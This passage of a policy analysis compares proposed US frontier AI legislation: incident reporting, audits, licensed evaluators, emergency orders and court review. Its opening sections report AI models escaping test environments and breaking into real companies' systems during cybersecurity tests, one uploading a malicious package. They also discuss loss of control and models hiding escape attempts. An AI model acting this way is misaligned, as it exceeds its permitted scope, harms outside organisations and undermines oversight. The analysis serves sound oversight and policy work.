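That report would have been confidential. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Rep. Erin Houchin called the escape the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." The July bill would let only officials see incident reports, including state attorneys general who choose to receive them. The public would have to rely on a yearly report to Congress, starting by January 2028, with anonymized and aggregated information.

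Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

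These cases are harder to classify than OpenAI's. The models were doing the kind of task their testers had set, but against targets the testers had not meant to include, so it is debatable whether the models evaded anyone's control. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. On the broad reading, Anthropic would have owed a report for each incident involving a frontier model, since the models went beyond the test's intended limits. The deception trigger would not apply, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

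The July bill also would not have required a report on any of the four incidents if the model involved was below the compute threshold, whatever the model did. Mythos 5 may well be above the threshold, but many Claude models are below it.

Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model had entered three companies' systems. On the broad reading, both developers would have had to report these incidents if their models were above the compute threshold. The bill does not specify whether a model that enters three companies' systems has caused one incident or three.

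It is less certain that the stronger powers would have applied in these cases. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary could have ordered an extra assessment by an IVO, which is allowed after a critical safety incident at a very large frontier developer. All four companies would probably be in that tier if they had a frontier model. To issue an emergency order, the Commerce Secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk. An autonomous cyberattack is a kind of conduct that qualifies, but the Secretary would also have needed evidence that further conduct of this kind could soon cause $1 billion in damage or hurt more than 50 people. A report arriving after three days would also have been more useful for restricting the next test than for stopping the break-in.

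Within days of the July incident, a House "kill switch" bill was unveiled that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted the act to include language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. His addition would fill a gap, because the act's July text requires developers to report an escape but sets no specific standard for preventing one.

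### Is the harm threshold too high?

Three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm. The figures in its definition of catastrophic risk, 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage, describe harm that could happen rather than harm that already has. The common complaint that the government would wait too long, until harm reached that scale, therefore mostly misreads the bill's reporting requirements.

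The complaint is stronger against the emergency power. Suppose a model breaks into one company and causes $2 million in damage. To reach $1 billion, it would have to do the same to 500 companies in what counts as a single incident. That is conceivable, since a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, but the Secretary would have to show from evidence about one break-in that it was a real possibility. A threshold of ten casualties or $100 million would make this easier to show. It would also widen what developers have to assess, but would barely change which incidents they report.

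Small harms that add up are a separate problem. If criminals used a model to cheat 100,000 people out of $20,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but each fraud could count as a separate incident. GAAIA did not have the single-incident condition, so it left more room to count the losses together.

The condition is useful because it reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for unusual dangers. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will eventually play a part in more than 50 serious injuries, as cars do every day. Without some limit on which injuries are added together, every popular model could present such a risk.

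Congress could treat harms with a common cause as one incident if they occur within a set period. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, similarly count all the damage from one storm within, say, 72 hours as a single loss. This rule would cover one model attacking 500 companies over a weekend, but not years of unrelated scams, which fraud law is better suited to handle.

### Defining loss of control

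The broad reading of "loss of control" would cover this year's break-outs, but it could also overwhelm the Under Secretary, who must review every developer's report. Suppose a company's models carry out 10 million tasks a day and exceed their permissions once per million. The company would have to file ten reports a day, mostly about trivial mistakes such as opening the wrong folder. The narrow reading avoids this problem but might miss the Hugging Face break-in.

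Khan's warning that loss of control has no accepted measurement is a stronger objection to a licensing test than to a reporting rule. A regulator can recognize that a model entered another company's network without measuring its general tendency to escape. A workable definition could cover events in which a model gains access to an outside system without permission or keeps acting after someone with authority tries to stop it. All the disclosed break-outs would meet the first criterion, while a file misplaced inside the company would meet neither.

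Congress should define "loss of control" in the statute. The July bill lets the Under Secretary set formats and procedures for reports and require additional information in them, but it does not clearly let the Under Secretary define the incidents that trigger a report. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would probably decide for itself what "loss of control" means, perhaps years after the first disputed incident.

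### The incentive not to look

A developer that keeps few logs will learn of few incidents, so under the July bill it would have little to report, while a careful competitor would have to file often. A report could also lead to a lawsuit, because the state attorneys general who opt in to receive reports could also sue the developer for violations.

In aviation, by contrast, American pilots and mechanics can report safety problems in confidence to a program run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. If someone reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally waive the penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

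A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that promptly reports a near miss, while leaving it liable for actual damage and for concealment. Without that protection, Trahan's near-miss requirement might make some companies less willing to look for near misses. Her "should have known" standard discourages such avoidance, since it makes ignorance a poor defense. The protection and the standard would work better together than either would alone, but regulators would still have to decide how much monitoring to expect of a careful developer.

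This year's record suggests that the disincentive is real but limited. Anthropic disclosed its four incidents without a federal law requiring it to, but by then the Hugging Face break-in had drawn attention to the problem. A less prominent company might not have disclosed similar incidents.

The number of reports would also be a poor measure of safety. It could fall because models had stopped trying to escape, or because they had become better at hiding their attempts. Officials would have to examine the underlying evidence to know which had happened.

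### Who would investigate

The July bill gives the Under Secretary no general power to demand a developer's logs or question its engineers after an incident. An IVO could examine a very large developer's unredacted records during an extra assessment. For other developers, the Under Secretary would have to rely mostly on the developer's own report. The Attorney General could demand documents in a lawsuit over a violation, but a developer that has an accident and reports it on time may not have violated anything.

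After a plane crash, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends its own investigators. It can subpoena records and witnesses, and federal law requires most airliners to carry flight recorders. The board cannot fine anyone, and people who sue for damages cannot use its final report as evidence. Airlines and manufacturers therefore have less reason to treat investigators as opponents.

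AI resembles aviation in that every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw in one copy is probably in all of them, much as a faulty part can affect every aircraft of the same type. But major NTSB investigations often take a year or more, and developers now replace models within months, so investigators working at that pace would learn little about the model currently on sale. They could still explain why several companies connected their test systems to the internet by mistake, a problem that carries over from one model to the next.

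AI investigators would also need logs of what a model did before and during an incident, much as crash investigators need a flight recorder. The July bill requires developers to keep audit reports and redacted material but not these logs, so developers could delete them before anyone asked for them. Requiring developers to keep the logs for a year, and for longer after a reported incident, would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

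The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal hub, guaranteed by statute, for collecting and analyzing AI incident reports. It argues, in part, that the existing databases from the OECD and the Responsible AI Collaborative depend on those organizations' continued support. A government body can be just as fragile. President Biden's administration created the Cyber Safety Review Board under an executive order, without subpoena power, to investigate major cyberattacks. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

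A statute would make an AI investigator harder to abolish but could not ensure that it was competent. Khan warned that a testing requirement in OpenAI's June proposal would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed, and an investigator with three engineers would have the same problem. Companies could also object that subpoenas would expose trade secrets, though the July bill already provides for IVOs to handle such material under security rules. Congress could limit the subpoena power to reported or suspected incidents and keep the investigators separate from the officials who bring penalty cases.

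## Published safety plans, audits and government evaluators

Incident reports reach the government after something has gone wrong. The July FRONTIER Act would also impose routine duties, with the heaviest falling on very large developers. The table shows what one such company would have to do, and when, from the day the bill becomes law.

| Duty | First due | How often after that | What the public would see |
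|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | One year after enactment | Yearly, or when key details change | The company's name on a list |
| Frontier AI framework | One year after enactment | Yearly review | The framework, minus redactions |
| Transparency report | With the first new or substantially modified model the company deploys | Each such model | The report, minus redactions |
| Compliance audit | Company hires an auditor within one year of enactment | Yearly | A summary and a redacted report |
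| IVO assessment | Company hires an IVO within one year of the first suitable license | At least every six months | A summary and a redacted report |

### What the company would have to write

Registration mainly shows who owns the company. Under the House text, a privately held developer lists everyone who holds a stake of at least 5 percent or held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50 percent or more. The filing would therefore include a foreign fund with 8 percent of a private lab, but not one with 40 percent of a publicly traded company. Securities law would make the 40 percent stake public anyway.

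The framework matters much more because the audits depend on it. It must cover nine topics, including how the company sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The bill lets each company set its own policy on these topics. For example, one developer could hold back any model that gives novices measurable help with a biological weapon, while another could hold back only models that at least double novices' success rate.

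The company must also "comply with" its framework, so breaking a promise in it would break the law. This gives the promises force, but it also gives developers a reason to make them vague. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of 60 days of outside testing. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days of a significant change.

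The transparency report covers one model at a time. It gives the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, along with a way to contact the company. The more useful part lists each assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer made under its framework, the results, and how far outsiders took part. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists the model's capabilities among the report's contents, but the bill does not, so they would appear only where a risk assessment had measured them. The bill prohibits knowingly false statements in this report but has no such rule for frameworks.

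A developer may redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details, material that would endanger public safety or national security, and its "risk-prevention mechanisms." The last ground is very broad, because a safety framework consists largely of risk-prevention mechanisms. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for five years and send the full version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. But the bill has no procedure for challenging a redaction in a framework or a transparency report. It is stricter about IVO reports. A company may redact them "only to the extent reasonably necessary," and the Under Secretary must review a disputed redaction within 30 days.

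### The yearly audit and the IVO

The compliance auditor checks whether the company has substantially followed its own framework. Suppose the framework requires a safety committee to review every model before release, and the company released two of its six models without that review. The auditor would report two deviations, the company's explanation for them and any recommendations. If the framework had never mentioned a committee, the auditor would have no deviation to report.

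The auditor would need relevant experience but no license. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The Under Secretary would get the full report, but the Attorney General, who would have to sue over a violation, would be entitled only to the redacted version.

An IVO has a license and a harder job, which is to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Each assessment would follow a short timetable:

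1. The IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the Under Secretary its response with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

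If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report.

The July bill contains no clear duty to follow the IVO's recommendations. Bullock found the same weakness in GAAIA, which might not require a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records to act on the auditor's advice. The July bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action," which could fill the gap. However, its fines apply to violations of listed subsections, such as refusing access or failing to file a response, and rejecting a recommendation is not listed.

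The system would also start slowly. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first license came six months later, the company would have until early 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first assessment could arrive as late as the summer of 2029.

### Can anyone apply the benefit-against-risk standard?

The IVO's job is to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. In symbols, a model passes if

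B > p x H

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do.

Suppose a model's expected benefits are $20 billion a year and each life is valued at $13 million, close to the figure the US Transportation Department uses to judge whether safety rules are worth their cost. This example ignores injuries and property damage.

| Deaths in one incident | Value of the harm | Yearly probability at which the model stops passing |
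|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.3 billion | None: it passes even if the incident is certain |
| 10,000 | $130 billion | About 15 percent |
| 10 million | $130 trillion | About 1 in 6,500 |

A model with a one-in-ten chance each year of killing 10,000 people would therefore meet the standard, which the sponsors can hardly have intended. The standard is much stricter for the worst catastrophes, but whether a model meets it then depends on a probability that nobody can measure. A model fails by a wide margin if its yearly chance of killing 10 million people is 1 in 1,000, but passes easily if that chance is 1 in 100,000. Current tests cannot distinguish those two cases.

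The benefits are uncertain too, because the bill does not specify what to compare the model with. If a rival already sells something nearly as good, most of the $20 billion in benefits would exist without this model. The improvement over the rival might be worth only $500 million, and the model would then fail the 10,000-death case at a yearly probability of about 0.4 percent instead of 15 percent.

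Comparing totals can also let a company skip a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose a model's expected catastrophic harm is $1 billion a year and a $10 million safeguard would halve it. The model already passes, so the standard does not require the safeguard. Negligence law often would, since a careful company takes precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Congress could fix this by also requiring every safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk it removes.

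Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks all the time, and demanding zero risk would ban every frontier model. These are fair points in the standard's favor, but a drug regulator has trial results from hundreds or thousands of patients, while an IVO would be estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

In practice, an IVO would probably not do this calculation. A license applicant must submit a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. An IVO might, for example, plan to check that a model's safeguards hold up against 500 hours of attack by skilled testers, which is a test an assessor could apply. The working standards would then be in the IVOs' plans. They could differ between IVOs, and a developer could choose the IVO whose standards it preferred.

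### Who writes the standards

Suppose a developer promises in its safety plan to restrict any model that raises novices' success rate in a simulated biological attack by 40 percentage points, and a new model raises it by 25. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its plan would find nothing wrong. A government rule setting minimum requirements for plans could make the developer include a threshold, a test and an outside tester, and the developer might meet those requirements too. Under a binding federal standard, the government would choose the threshold. If it chose 15 points, the developer would have to restrict the model regardless of its plan.

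| Proposal | What the company would have to meet | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| GAAIA (June) | Its own plan, minimum quality rules that Commerce could write, and an IVO's view of whether its safeguards are adequate | Licensed IVOs that the company hires |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Its own plan, minimum requirements that Commerce must write and, for very large developers, the benefit-against-risk standard | An auditor and a licensed IVO, both of which the company hires |
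| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | No binding federal safety standards | A federal evaluation program |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | No imminent risk of a listed catastrophe | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Its own plan, plus limits and human oversight that CAISI could require | Government staff inside the company, as well as outside evaluators |
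| MONITOR Act (December) | The government's conditions for approval | The government, before release |

GAAIA's requirements would be among the lighter ones. Companies would publish and follow their own plans, and Commerce could set minimum quality standards for them, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). CAISI would also write voluntary guidelines on matters such as resistance to attack and tampering, according to the office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

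The July bill made it mandatory, rather than optional, for Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and gave it 180 days to do so. A determined Under Secretary could use this power to get close to binding standards. If a rule required every framework to commit the company to a certain level of security for its weights, the company would have to make that commitment and keep it. A company could object that Congress asked for rules about a document, not about security. It could also argue that it can't be fined for breaking the rules, because the fines cover violations of the section on frameworks and audits, and the rules come under a different section. Congress could settle both questions by adding a sentence to the bill.

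Of the three newest bills, Hashim and colleagues call Trahan's revision the least prescriptive, while MONITOR is a licensing system. Anthropic's draft is harder to place on this scale because its evaluators would look for danger rather than apply a general standard of adequate care. They would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to Commerce, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The listed risks come from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control. A company with careless procedures but no imminent danger could pass such an evaluation.

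The case against federal standards is mostly that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that supports the July bill. In *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, he argued that the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so writing "perfect rules and freezing them in place" would fail. He wants competing verifiers who are held accountable for real-world results. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation also expects IVOs to adapt as fixed rules could not.

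The objection is good against a detailed statute but weaker against an agency that can revise its rules, and the July bill already requires the Under Secretary to review the framework rules every year. Rep. Sara Jacobs made the opposite case in her office's release announcing the SAFE AI outline: "No industry gets to police itself." Her argument is strongest where the companies' interests differ most from everyone else's, such as in deciding how much risk to strangers is acceptable. Companies know more about how to secure a data center, but that expertise doesn't give them special authority to decide how many deaths to risk.

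### California's first year

California's SB 53 has mostly relied on companies to write and follow their own plans since it took effect in January 2026. Bullock, writing five months later, approved of this light regulation but wrote that Elon Musk's company xAI had complied by publishing a "barebones framework" that described its safety practices in cursory, general terms, and that the state had no realistic way to make xAI match its competitors. This is one commentator's view of one company, but such a result is to be expected when a law specifies which topics a plan must cover and not how good the plan must be.

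In November, a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment published a longer analysis of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) goes through the law's components one at a time, explaining why each matters, how the statute treats it and what trade-offs officials face in carrying it out. The title describes the arrangement in SB 53, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then verify the companies' claims.

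They find that some frontier AI risks that were hypothetical before SB 53 passed are now documented. California still has basic choices to make, including how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover and which incident reports to examine first. They also conclude that the state needs a stronger supply of evaluators and better information about serious incidents. These recommendations suggest that verification is the less developed half of the bargain.

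The study is a guide to implementation, so it is better evidence about how to design such a law than about whether SB 53 has made any model safer. The lesson for Congress is that publication can start quickly, but a system for checking what is published takes longer to build.

The contributors' later jobs also show how small the field is. After working on the study, one of its 13 writers joined Anthropic and another joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, who advised the group, is now at OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but any new system of evaluators would hire from the same few hundred people as the companies it evaluates.

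### Evaluators the company hires

Letting companies choose and pay their evaluators is the easiest system to start, because it needs little public money and lets evaluators offer salaries that attract people from the industry. But evaluators may compete by being lenient. Bullock predicts this "race to the bottom" for Illinois, whose law requires only competent auditors and "generally accepted auditing standards." He expected GAAIA to do better because federal rules would govern licenses and conflicts of interest.

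The July bill would set such rules for IVOs. But for the yearly compliance audit, it uses almost the same general language as Illinois, and its rules on licenses and conflicts do not cover those auditors. So Bullock's argument against the Illinois system also applies to half of the July bill's system. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, has asked Congress to clarify the auditing provisions.

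Accounting provides the best-known warning. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors, restricting the consulting they can sell to audit clients and requiring a new lead partner on each audit every five years. In 2023, the board's inspectors still found that about 46 percent of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, though they deliberately choose risky audits.

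The July bill bans financial interests between auditor and developer, but a consulting contract is arguably not a financial interest. The bill also does not require a company to change auditors. A developer may restrict the yearly auditor's note-taking and stop the auditor from copying or keeping material, whereas auditors of public companies must keep their working papers for seven years so that inspectors can check them. Germer (2026), an accounting writer, makes a similar criticism in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, saying that the bill lacks records made at the time of the events and truly independent verification. The IVO provisions are better on records, since they require IVOs to keep their supporting material for at least five years.

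The market for AI audits would be much smaller than the market for financial audits. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. If three IVOs shared five clients, an IVO with two clients would lose half its income when one of them left. The July bill requires IVOs to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but their only guaranteed customers would be AI companies.

The bill does give IVOs some reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO that expects serious trouble has good reason to put its concerns in writing. But poor safeguards may never lead to a catastrophe, and a disappointed client can leave next year. The Government Accountability Office would report annually on whether the market was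 competitive and independent, which would help Congress notice a problem but not prevent it.

### Evaluators the government assigns

The Under Secretary could instead choose an IVO for each developer and pay it from a common pool of fees. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this idea. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories polluted less.

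The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. It also concerned smoke and wastewater, which a second auditor can measure again with the same instruments, whereas two competent IVOs could disagree in good faith about a model. The July bill already has something like the rechecks, because the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. Assigning the IVOs as well would require only a small amendment, but with three firms to choose from, the assignment could not be very random.

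### Government staff inside the company

SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies. Khan thinks that, with so few labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. Ten evaluators at each of five companies would cost only $20 million a year, at $400,000 per evaluator including overhead.

Finding 50 people who are good enough would be difficult. The regular federal pay scale stops a little under $200,000, and a frontier lab can pay an experienced researcher several times that. A regulator that cannot match the companies' expertise may end up relying on their staff. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and its own engineers did not fully understand the flight-control system that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

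The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States, and moves them after several years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. Having inspectors on site helps, but they can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. The damage had developed over years while government inspectors worked there.

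Companies worry about secrecy under any of these systems. An IVO with two clients would know the secrets of two competitors, and its staff might later work for a third. Federal employees can go to prison for revealing trade secrets, but a company in a dispute with the administration might reasonably fear that its resident evaluators would report to officials looking for leverage. Evaluators could do most of their work on the company's own machines, as the July bill allows, but they would still need to keep notes so that others could check their conclusions later.

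Officials who have worked with unreleased models for a year are also better prepared for the next emergency. Bullock argues more generally that serious regulation may become necessary within a few years and that an agency cannot acquire the expertise in days or months. In *What They're Saying*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment hopes that third-party evaluation would build some of the same capacity. The July bill would send each IVO's full report to the Under Secretary, who could also ask for the supporting material, but officials would learn less from reading about a model than from testing it themselves.

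SAFE seems to combine the two approaches. Its Republican sponsor, Rep. Celeste Maloy, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. Private specialists could test for particular dangers, such as biological misuse, while resident officials could watch the company's daily use of its models. Using both would cost more than either alone, but even $50 million a year is small compared with a training budget in the billions.

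### The offices that would run all this

The executive branch set up CAISI, which has no formal authorization from Congress, as the news site FedScoop notes. GAAIA would have authorized CAISI and funding of $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, though Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately. Bullock describes CAISI moving out of the standards agency that now houses it and into a partly regulatory role.

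The July bill does not mention CAISI. It assigns nearly all responsibilities to a new Under Secretary, a position it creates in one line of the definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill has no section establishing the office, no authorized funding and no special hiring power. GAAIA would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the usual federal scale. The Under Secretary could charge registration fees only to cover the registry's cost, so the fees could not pay anyone to license IVOs or read their reports.

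The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. A quick appointment would help, because the new office would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks and IVOs, define the modifications that trigger new disclosures, and open two confidential reporting channels. Even an experienced agency would struggle to finish contested rules that fast. According to the forum post, the result will be an "unprepared, underpowered office" if the text stays as it is, and CAISI probably wouldn't do much better after the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

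SAFE's sponsors did not state a budget for its Commerce Department regulator in the November announcement. MONITOR's regulator would need the most dependable funding of any in the newest bills, because an understaffed licensing office would delay every release.

Under the July bill, a slow office would have the opposite effect. Companies would have to publish frameworks a year after enactment even if the rules for those frameworks were late, but they would have to hire an IVO only after the Under Secretary had licensed one. An Under Secretary with no staff, or no interest in the job, could put off the bill's most demanding check indefinitely by not licensing any. Congress could prevent this by setting a date after which government evaluators would do the assessments if no IVO was available.

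## Powers to block, license or slow a model

The federal proposals contain four powers to block, license or slow a model, and they differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. Suppose an outside evaluator concludes that a new model could help a small group shut down a power grid, but the developer disagrees and plans to release it anyway. Whether an official could stop the release depends on which powers Congress has granted.

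| Power | What the government could do | If officials do nothing | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Halt or restrict a model that poses an immediate danger | The model stays in use | July FRONTIER Act |
| Corrective order | Make a developer fix a specific fault, while the model may stay in use | The fault remains | Revised FRONTIER Act |
| Approval before release | Refuse permission to release a model | The model stays off the market | MONITOR Act |
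| Limit on capability growth | Cap how fast a company's models improve, or what goes into building them | The company sets its own pace | SAFE AI Act |

An understaffed office would therefore leave companies free under three of these powers and hold them up under the approval requirement.

### The July bill's emergency order

The House text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending." The power would apply to frontier developers of every size. An order could stop a model completely, ban one use, cut off one group of customers, or let the model run only with specified safeguards.

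A case might begin with an IVO. One that concludes a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The procedure then has five steps:

1. **Notice.** The Secretary tells the developer about the danger and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there is no time for this, the Secretary must explain why in writing.
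2. **Provisional order.** This takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. It requires only a preliminary determination of the risk.
3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request one, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. The government must hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
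4. **Final order.** This requires a written finding with the facts and main reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts.
5. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

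The deadlines give the Secretary little time to issue a final order. If a developer receives a provisional order on March 1 and requests a hearing on March 11, the ruling is due by April 10 and the order expires on April 15. The Secretary must issue any final order before then, because a final order requires a provisional order that is still in force, and the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the developer requests its hearing on the first day, the provisional order could expire sooner, because it also expires seven days after the ruling.

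The bill does not define "adequate evidence." Federal agencies use the same phrase when they suspend a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. That standard is low, but defensible for a stop of a few weeks.

The finding behind a final order must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk, which the assessment must then apply. The Secretary can therefore avoid this requirement by never publishing any methods. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but can overrule that official.

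Each order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the danger has passed, and must respond within 14 days if a developer asks for it to be lifted.

An order would also apply to modified versions of the blocked model and, unless it provides otherwise, to later models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights. The Secretary also could not use the power against a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

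### Forty-five days without a judge

A developer ordinarily cannot challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire instead, the developer ordinarily never gets to challenge it. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days, long enough for a competitor to release its own, without having to defend the decision to a judge.

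The bill makes an exception for constitutional claims, but describes them as claims that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. That wording does not clearly cover a developer that accepts the law but believes the order is punishment for criticizing the president. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a court might hear the case anyway. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the exception to claims about how the Secretary used the power.

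Publicity is only a partial check on this power, because the Secretary would have to publish just final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The Secretary would, however, have to send every order to four congressional committees within three days.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) instead proposes that the regulator set safety standards that never fall below a level already established. Emergency power would be a backup for threats that develop faster than those standards, "subject to prompt judicial review." Requiring a judge's approval for any stop longer than two weeks would be one way to make review prompt. Federal courts already apply a similar limit to their own emergency orders, which generally expire after 14 days if the judge issued them without hearing the other side.

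The July bill would also protect developers by making its emergency section the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask the court to block an action that bypassed the section. Officials could try to avoid this rule by citing another reason, such as ordinary national security, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The rule covers only frontier models, so it would not protect a developer's smaller ones.

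### Corrective orders

Under the July bill, the Secretary can describe corrective action in an emergency order, but can issue one only in an emergency. A company that let 3,000 employees open the files holding its best model's weights would be careless, but this might not be an imminent catastrophic risk.

Rep. Lori Trahan's November revision adds corrective orders, with which an official could tell a company to restrict access within two weeks while customers kept using the model. Officials are more likely to use these orders than to shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users. They could also use them to enforce an IVO's recommendations, which the July bill does not clearly require a developer to follow.

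The reach of corrective orders depends on how serious a fault must be before an official can issue one. If any departure from a company's safety plan were enough, officials could find themselves managing the company's security department. If the fault had to create an immediate danger, the order would add little to the emergency power. An appeal procedure matters too, since a company might reasonably believe that the official's fix would make the model less safe.

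### Anthropic's draft would put the court first

Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the Commerce Department would need a court order to block a model. Hashim explains that it would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings, that the model poses a risk. The risk would have to be both catastrophic and imminent. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

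Anthropic's draft differs most from the July bill when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose early tests suggest a 30 percent chance that a model can carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, and better tests will take three weeks. A Secretary with the July bill's power could plausibly restrict the model during those weeks and defend the decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available while government lawyers tried to persuade a judge who had never seen the evidence.

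The draft would also have the judge consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm of not issuing an order. A sensible judge would probably consider that harm anyway, but the omission favors the developer in close cases.

Calvin also argued that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later suggested that future proposals would address some of the draft's problems.

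Anthropic's experience is one reason to involve a judge early. The company had recently faced improvised federal restrictions, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought it feared the government's power over Anthropic more than the government's weakness toward everyone else. Courts can still act within hours when someone asks for a temporary restraining order, so a bill could use that procedure and tell the judge to weigh the danger on both sides.

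### Approval before release

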